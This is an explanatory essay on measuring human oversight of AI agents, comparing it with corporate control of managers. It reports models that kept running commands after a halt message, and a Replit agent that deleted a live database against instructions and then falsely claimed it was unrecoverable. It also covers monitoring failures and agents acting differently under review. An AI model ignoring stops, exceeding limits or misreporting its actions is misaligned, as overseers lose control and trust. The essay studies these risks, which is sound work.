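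In any given year, activists leave most heavily traded and most thinly traded companies alone, but for different reasons. At heavily traded companies, managers change course when activists have more money to spend, so the low rate of campaigns partly reflects deterrence. At thinly traded ones, more activist money neither clearly changes managers' behavior nor clearly raises the risk of a campaign, so the low rate looks much more like a sign that activists are powerless. But a founder or family with a large block of shares may still have firm control over the managers, and such a block is one reason why shares trade thinly.

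The data on threatened companies also end in 2011, long before the 2022 voting rules changed how contests work. According to Governance Intelligence, there were 64% fewer American proxy contests in the first half of 2026 than in 2022, but that count doesn't measure the threat felt at companies no activist has approached. Finding out whether their managers are more or less afraid than in 2011 would require repeating the comparison with newer data.

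## Usage records of people interrupting AI agents

People now delegate work to AI agents as well as to managers, and the software records their interventions much more fully than companies record pressure on a chief executive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and a coding agent, Claude Code, which reads and changes a program's files and runs commands, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result.

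An AI agent can have several principals. The user gives it tasks, and the business that deploys it can limit what it may do. Garner Health, for example, chose a default permission setting for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The developer trains the model, sets the product's defaults and can withdraw the product from everyone. Principals may disagree, as shareholders do, but they have no election to settle their disagreements.

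### What people can do to an agent

| Act | What the person does | Nearest corporate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows an action before the agent takes it | A board's consent to a merger |
| Interruption | Stops the agent before it finishes its turn | Pressure on a chief executive to change course |
| Override | Stops, reverses or replaces an action | A board's reversal of a manager's decision |
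| Revocation | Withdraws the agent's permissions, or the agent itself | A cut in a manager's powers, or a dismissal |

A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next. The categories overlap, because a person who interrupts an agent also overrides whatever it was doing, even if they have no complaint about the work.

The corporate comparison is strongest for revocation and weakest for interruption. An activist campaign can cost millions of dollars and usually needs other shareholders' support, while a user can stop an agent with a keystroke. Users are more likely to be limited by attention than by money, because they have to notice a problem while the agent is still working.

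### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic used two sets of data. The first came from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. The second was a sample of nearly a million tool calls, or single actions, by agents that other businesses had built on its models, but Anthropic could not link one action to the next. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

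By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could let it approve everything automatically.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | New users: about 20% | Users with 750 sessions: over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Users with about 10 sessions: 5% | More experienced users: about 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | August 2025: 5.4 | December 2025: 3.3 |
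| Tool calls with some human involvement | Simplest tasks: 87% | Complex tasks: 67% |

Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. But the number of interventions is averaged over all sessions, so the two trends may reflect different work. The figures for human involvement are upper limits because Claude sometimes recorded involvement where there was none.

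People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 14% of cases, they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. About half of the interruptions seem to have been about how the agent was doing the task, and some were not criticism.

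### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 3 of which are mistakes. A new user who checks every action refuses those 3 and never needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts it 3 times, so interruptions rise from zero to three even though both users stop the same mistakes.

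Longer turns could produce the same increase without any change in vigilance. If a user has the same chance p of stepping in at each action, the chance of an interruption during a turn of n actions is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5%, this is about 5% for a turn of 10 actions and 9% for one of 19. Experienced users may well have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. But it rated expertise in the task, not experience with the tool.

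The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. They also reached that point months after signing up, when the models had improved.

Growing trust would explain why automatic approval gradually became more common, and better models would explain why Anthropic's staff intervened less while succeeding more often. Better models are probably not the whole explanation, because the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when each new model was released.

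Users may instead have been paying less attention, which would be more worrying. Someone who rarely checks an agent's work would also switch to automatic approval and intervene less often. More frequent interruptions could still fit this explanation, because a user can notice that an agent is slow or stuck without checking what it has done.

### Signs of attention and inattention

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone does not prove that people were careless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They seem to have examined the plans much more closely than the individual steps.

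In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people similarly made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Counting interruptions misses this control, because a user who gives precise instructions at the start may never need to step in. It can also miss failures of control. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without getting any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These users stopped using the agent for the task without managing to redirect it.

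Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and their own time and fatigue. People are running more agents at once, which leaves them less time to watch each one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week. In a study of Anthropic's own workforce, described in Fortin's *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (2026), agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to answer. A waiting agent is still under control, but the figure suggests that agents need more attention than people can give.

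Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of current agents makes effective oversight difficult, and that long use of AI weakens the skills oversight requires. If they are right, people could interrupt agents less often because they notice fewer mistakes, even if the agents make just as many.

### Independent data on coding agents

Most of these figures come from companies that sell agents, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. The intervention rate is therefore either 4.5% or about 50%, depending on whether it includes pushback after the agent has finished.

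Researchers also differ on what counts as a complaint. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project to simulate users of coding agents, counts a question as a correction if it casts doubt on one of the agent's choices. Another scheme might count the same question as a request for information.

The interruption rate in Baumann and colleagues' data was stable over eight months, even though people delegated much more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code people kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. Better agents might have reduced interruptions, but users may also have given them harder tasks. The developers in this sample were early adopters, yet they interrupted about as often as Anthropic's new users and half as often as its experienced ones. Claude Code stopped to ask them for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than they interrupted it, whereas Anthropic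 had found that it asked more often than users interrupted.

When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, people kept 65% of it, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. But an automated security check found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Different kinds of projects may explain some of this gap, but it is still a reason not to treat a low rejection rate as a sign of good work.

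### When software does the approving

Developers are now letting software approve agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's riskier actions in place of the user. In the paper's illustration of its use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would previously have required a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, and the other three went to the user. OpenAI monitors how often users override the system but has not published the rate.

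In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can still interrupt the agent, but the software now makes most of the small decisions that used to leave a record of human supervision. A comparison of human approvals before and after the change would therefore mostly measure the change in the product.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that in about 7% of chats in the automatic-review mode of the coding tool Cursor, the software interrupted the user at least once to ask for a decision. This figure therefore cannot be compared with the 5–9% of turns in which users interrupted Claude.

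### Rejected work and revoked permissions

It is harder to find out how often people undo an agent's actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, but did not count how many of the others people reversed. Coding data provide a partial substitute, because developers can decline to use an agent's work. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the finished work, mainly because people left code out.

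Developers also reject many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), project maintainers rejected 46% of agents' proposed fixes. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found clear agent failure in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. If that share applied to the 46%, about 16 of every 100 proposed fixes would have been clear failures.

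*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of them. Counting these as overrides would be like counting a chief executive's departure as a dismissal because nobody had asked the executive to stay.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of revoked permissions. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, but did not report how many had later deleted one. There also seems to be no general count of agents that businesses have withdrawn. Developers announce when they retire a model, but they usually offer a newer one in its place, so these retirements are more like planned successions than dismissals.

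### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has spent much longer counting how often people take over from a machine. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads had to report every "disengagement", in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology, although several companies doubted their value.

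A self-driving car's disengagement rate, which measures how often the driver takes over, depends on the driver as well as the car. Imagine two identical cars that would each make five dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles. One driver takes over at the slightest doubt, 50 times, and the other only when danger is obvious, 5 times. The first car's rate is ten times higher, though the cars are equally safe and its driver is more careful. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* points out that companies can also lower their rate by choosing easier roads. The blogger brad (2019) argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the measure could even push companies into unsafe behavior.

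The self-driving car company Cruise did about 95% of its California testing in San Francisco, where traffic is complex. According to Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, or takeovers by the human driver, in two months of 2017. Other drivers may have caused some of the crashes, but the case shows that few disengagements do not guarantee an uneventful drive.

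The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service, so more of a company's driving could go uncounted as its cars improved. The California Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

In April 2026, California adopted new rules that replace disengagements with measures such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old count "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included routine and precautionary takeovers. Test drivers' takeovers now count only if they follow a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This change is sensible for judging the cars but makes the records less useful for judging human control, since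 a precautionary takeover is good evidence that the driver was paying attention and could take over.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to. OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to adjust and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

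In ChatGPT, GPT-4o mostly talked to people and was hardly an agent in the full sense, but the case shows how a revocation can fail. As with Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI had the right to remove GPT-4o but found the consequences unacceptable. The resistance came from people who relied on the model, and there is no sign that the model did anything to prevent its removal. The developer and some users, both principals, wanted opposite things.

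OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. By then it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm the models sounded. It said only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

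This time OpenAI did not reverse GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users tried to build their own versions. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers for use in their own products. A list of withdrawn models would therefore have to record who lost access and whether they later got it back.

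## Experiments and tests of whether people can redirect AI agents

Usage records show how often people stop AI agents, but rarely whether they stop the right actions. Researchers who study companies faced the same problem, so they asked how much more likely chief executives are to leave after bad results than after good ones. The equivalent measure for AI agents is how much more likely people are to stop a harmful action than a harmless one.

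Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and two overseers, Ana and Ben, each stop 500.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Harmless actions stopped | 460 of 9,900 (4.6%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
| All actions stopped | 5% | 5% |

Ana and Ben have the same override rate, but only Ana can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Ben does no better than he would by stopping actions at random.

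*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. Ana's 40% is her hit rate and her 4.6% is her false-alarm rate. Psychologists combine the two rates into separate measures of discernment and caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and a lower c means the overseer is more inclined to stop actions of either kind. Ana's d′ is about 1.4 and Ben's is zero.

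To calculate these figures, someone has to know about the harmful actions that nobody stopped. If people discover only 50 of the 100 harmful actions, including the 40 Ana stopped, her hit rate appears to be 80%. Failures that nobody sees also lower the override rate, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) warns that even consequential ones may go unnoticed. An auditor could check a random 1,000 of the actions each overseer let through, but would expect to find only about 6 harmful ones in Ana's sample and 10 in Ben's, too few to tell the overseers apart reliably. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, and they can also assign people to conditions at random.

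### Standing rules and case-by-case approval

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan measured how many of the 7 overreaching actions people blocked and how much of the required work they allowed. Both measures are necessary because refusing everything would block all of the overreach but get nothing done.

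People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead. In another group, software approved some actions and referred the rest to the user, which blocked 53.9% of the overreach and let 96.9% of the required actions go ahead. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group also completed most of the required work but blocked only 39.6% of the overreach.

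The rules gave so little protection because people left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. In the second group, the software referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the user had also approved those that went ahead.

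The shortfall of about 20 percentage points compared with approving every action is statistically reliable, but the gap with the software group is not after correction for multiple tests. Yan added some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, though excluding them gave a similar result. A bigger problem is that overreach is not always harmful. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the help. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so surveys of that feeling would not have shown the difference.

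### Whether people notice planted errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a defect in two others, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

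Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They were not typing for 62% of that time, compared with about 42% when they failed. They were presumably reading or thinking, so anyone judging effort by keystrokes could mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones.

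Better programmers caught more defects, but people who often used AI agents caught no more than people who seldom used them. This casts some doubt on whether the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often were also better at catching mistakes.

*EduPanel* (2026) also measures false alarms. Education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Yet they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%). Counting only changed ratings would therefore have missed most of what they noticed.

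Better displays of an AI agent's work may not help users catch errors as much as they think. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

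### Software as the reviewer

Software now approves many agents' actions, so researchers have begun giving it the same tests. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Using several reviewers clearly helps, but Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors partly by flagging more things.

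*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, using customer reviews as evidence. Half of the recommendations broke a requirement, and a review always revealed it. The models rejected at least 99% of these bad recommendations, and the main problem was false alarms, in which they rejected good ones. Some models raised more false alarms when a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully an assistant had checked it. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Three models with openly available weights accounted for most of this effect, and two of Anthropic's models barely changed. The study does not show how well any of the models would catch an error when the evidence is missing.

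False alarms matter more when harmful actions are rare. The last column below shows what each pair of rates would produce if 1% of items were faulty.

| Overseer | Faulty items stopped | Sound items stopped | Sound items stopped for each faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approving every action (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 10 |
| People and software together (Yan) | 53.9% | 3.1% | 6 |
| Education experts (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 23 |
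| Most suspicious AI model (Chen and colleagues) | About 100% | 96% | 95 |

These tasks differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking. The table also doesn't account for the possibility that overseers may behave differently when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI model that reviewed drafts containing at most one wrong figure. The researchers told it how common errors were, that each lookup took 3 minutes, and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In 96% of its reviews, the model looked up either every line or none. It switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

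This saves effort, but oversight can disappear as agents improve. If the error rate falls from 6% to 1%, a reviewer like this stops looking anything up, and the share of errors it catches may fall from 100% to almost nothing. The override rate also falls, and an observer could easily attribute the whole decline to better agents.

### When to take back control

An overseer who cannot watch everything might concentrate on the times when errors are likeliest. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an agent whose mistakes lead to further mistakes, for example because it misreads a failed test and then edits the wrong file. In its simplest form, the expected number of incidents per hour at time t is:

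λ(t) = μ + the sum over past incidents of α × e^(−β(t − t_i))

Here μ is the rate when nothing has gone wrong recently, t_i is the time of a past incident, α is how much each incident adds to the rate, and β is how quickly that addition fades.

Suppose μ is 0.1, α is 0.6 and β is 1. Right after an incident, the rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 an hour, and two hours later it has fallen to about 0.18. If a person's time is well spent only while the rate is above 0.3, the person should take over for about 66 minutes. If a second incident follows half an hour after the first, the takeover should last about 94 minutes from the second incident.

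The full model also includes the cost of human work, checking and handovers. When the researchers simulated it with agents in charge at the start, people were in control 46% of the time. This fell to 1% when each incident raised the risk half as much, and rose to 74% when it raised the risk one and a half times as much. Human control also fell from 76% of the time to 14% as the cost of human work rose from 25% below the starting assumption to 25% above it, although the agent was no safer. A falling intervention rate may therefore mean only that supervision has become more expensive, just as a costly dismissal can keep a poor chief executive in the job.

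Records of real agents give the model's main assumption some support. In two data sets, including earlier errors improved forecasts of later ones. But errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, rather than because one error causes the next. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens, and the researchers say that it does not cover emergencies that need an immediate stop.

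People may relax their checking sooner than they should under the model. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

### Drills that do not wait for a failure

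An organization can test its control over an agent before anything goes wrong, ideally on a copy of its systems.

| Test | What the tester does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Slips known errors into the agent's work | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| Stop drill | Orders a halt in the middle of a task | Time and further actions before everything stops |
| Redirection drill | Changes a goal or limit in the middle of a task | Whether the remaining work follows the new instruction |
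| Rollback drill | Has someone undo a finished task | Share of changes reversed, and how long it takes |
| Substitution drill | Withdraws the agent for a day | Share of the work that still gets done, and at what cost |

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents checking a server's health would stop when told to. After its first or second command, each agent received a message saying that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no more commands. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, continued in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. They acknowledged the message every time it appeared in the conversation but never mentioned it when it appeared in the server's output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

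Munirathinam then added a program outside the model that shut the agent down when the halt message appeared. The program worked in all 120 trials across six models, whereas requests alone stopped agents 23% of the time on the same task. A requested stop, like an advisory shareholder vote, depends on the recipient to act on it. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well comply more often. Agents also have good reason to distrust instructions in a server's output, because an attacker could have put them there. Both points favor an enforced stop, which does not depend on the agent's judgment.

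An intervention can be useful without ending the task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who pauses a self-parking car while children pass, or briefly takes the wheel to avoid the roots of a tree, and then lets the car finish. Herrmann argues that people who have to do this routinely should replace or reconfigure the system. A high intervention rate may therefore mean that the system is responsive, that it was badly chosen, or both.

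Rollback needs its own test because the agent's account of the damage may be wrong. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then incorrectly reported that nobody could recover the database.

A real revocation in June 2026 tested whether a developer could withdraw its models selectively. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until July 1. Anthropic could revoke access, but only with far more disruption than the order required.

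### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". It does not specify how often they should intervene. This is sensible, because a company required to override 2% of actions could meet the quota by stopping harmless ones. But it means the law requires only that people be able to intervene, so a low override rate is no evidence that a company has broken it.

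The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They also note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 14 will not cover every agent.

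Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may resume.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Perez describes an accident that illustrates why. For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, though it was within reach and anyone was allowed to use it.

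Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and they found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. In the incidents involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, rather than the legal authority. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to intervene, because an action that somebody stops in time may never cause a reportable incident.

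### Where the comparison with managers breaks down

Studies of companies under threat suggest that managers may behave well because they fear dismissal. An AI agent may not respond to threats in that way, because it has no salary or career to protect and may start each task with no memory of having been stopped before. A developer can use records of overrides to train later versions, but this changes the agent directly, without relying on fear. A low override rate is therefore weaker evidence of deterrence than a low dismissal rate.

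An experimenter could test whether the prospect of review deters AI agents from harmful actions by telling some agents that a person will review every action and others that nobody will. If both groups took equally many harmful actions, the prospect of review would not be deterring them. If the agents who expected review took fewer, their behavior under supervision would be a poor guide to their behavior without it.

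Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviews of finished output miss errors and testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance. But an agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions an hour, and a person who needs 20 seconds to check each one can check only 180 in that time. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they skipped or gave up on reading the reasoning an agent displays because it took too much time or attention. A board, by contrast, has months to judge a chief executive and does not have to approve every decision.

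Delegation makes removal harder to define. Suppose an agent assigns parts of a task to nine others. If a person stops the first agent and the other nine continue, a task record might still show the whole job as halted. A dismissed chief executive's staff also stay at work, but they report to the successor, whereas the nine agents may keep following the old instructions. A stop drill should therefore continue until every agent has stopped.

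Finally, dependence can make an agent costly to remove even if the legal right and the stop button remain. Suppose an agent does work that once occupied 40 people. If the company keeps 30 of them, losing the agent costs $10,000 a day for the 20 working days it takes to hire the rest, or $200,000. If it keeps only 10, the loss is $30,000 a day for 60 days, or $1.8 million. The company would remove an agent whose mistakes cost it $1 million in the first case, but has reason to tolerate it in the second. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a similar concern about whole societies, where people lose influence step by step as AI takes over what they used to do. A substitution drill could reveal growing dependence in a company years before anyone tries to remove the agent, while it is still fairly cheap to keep enough people who know the work.
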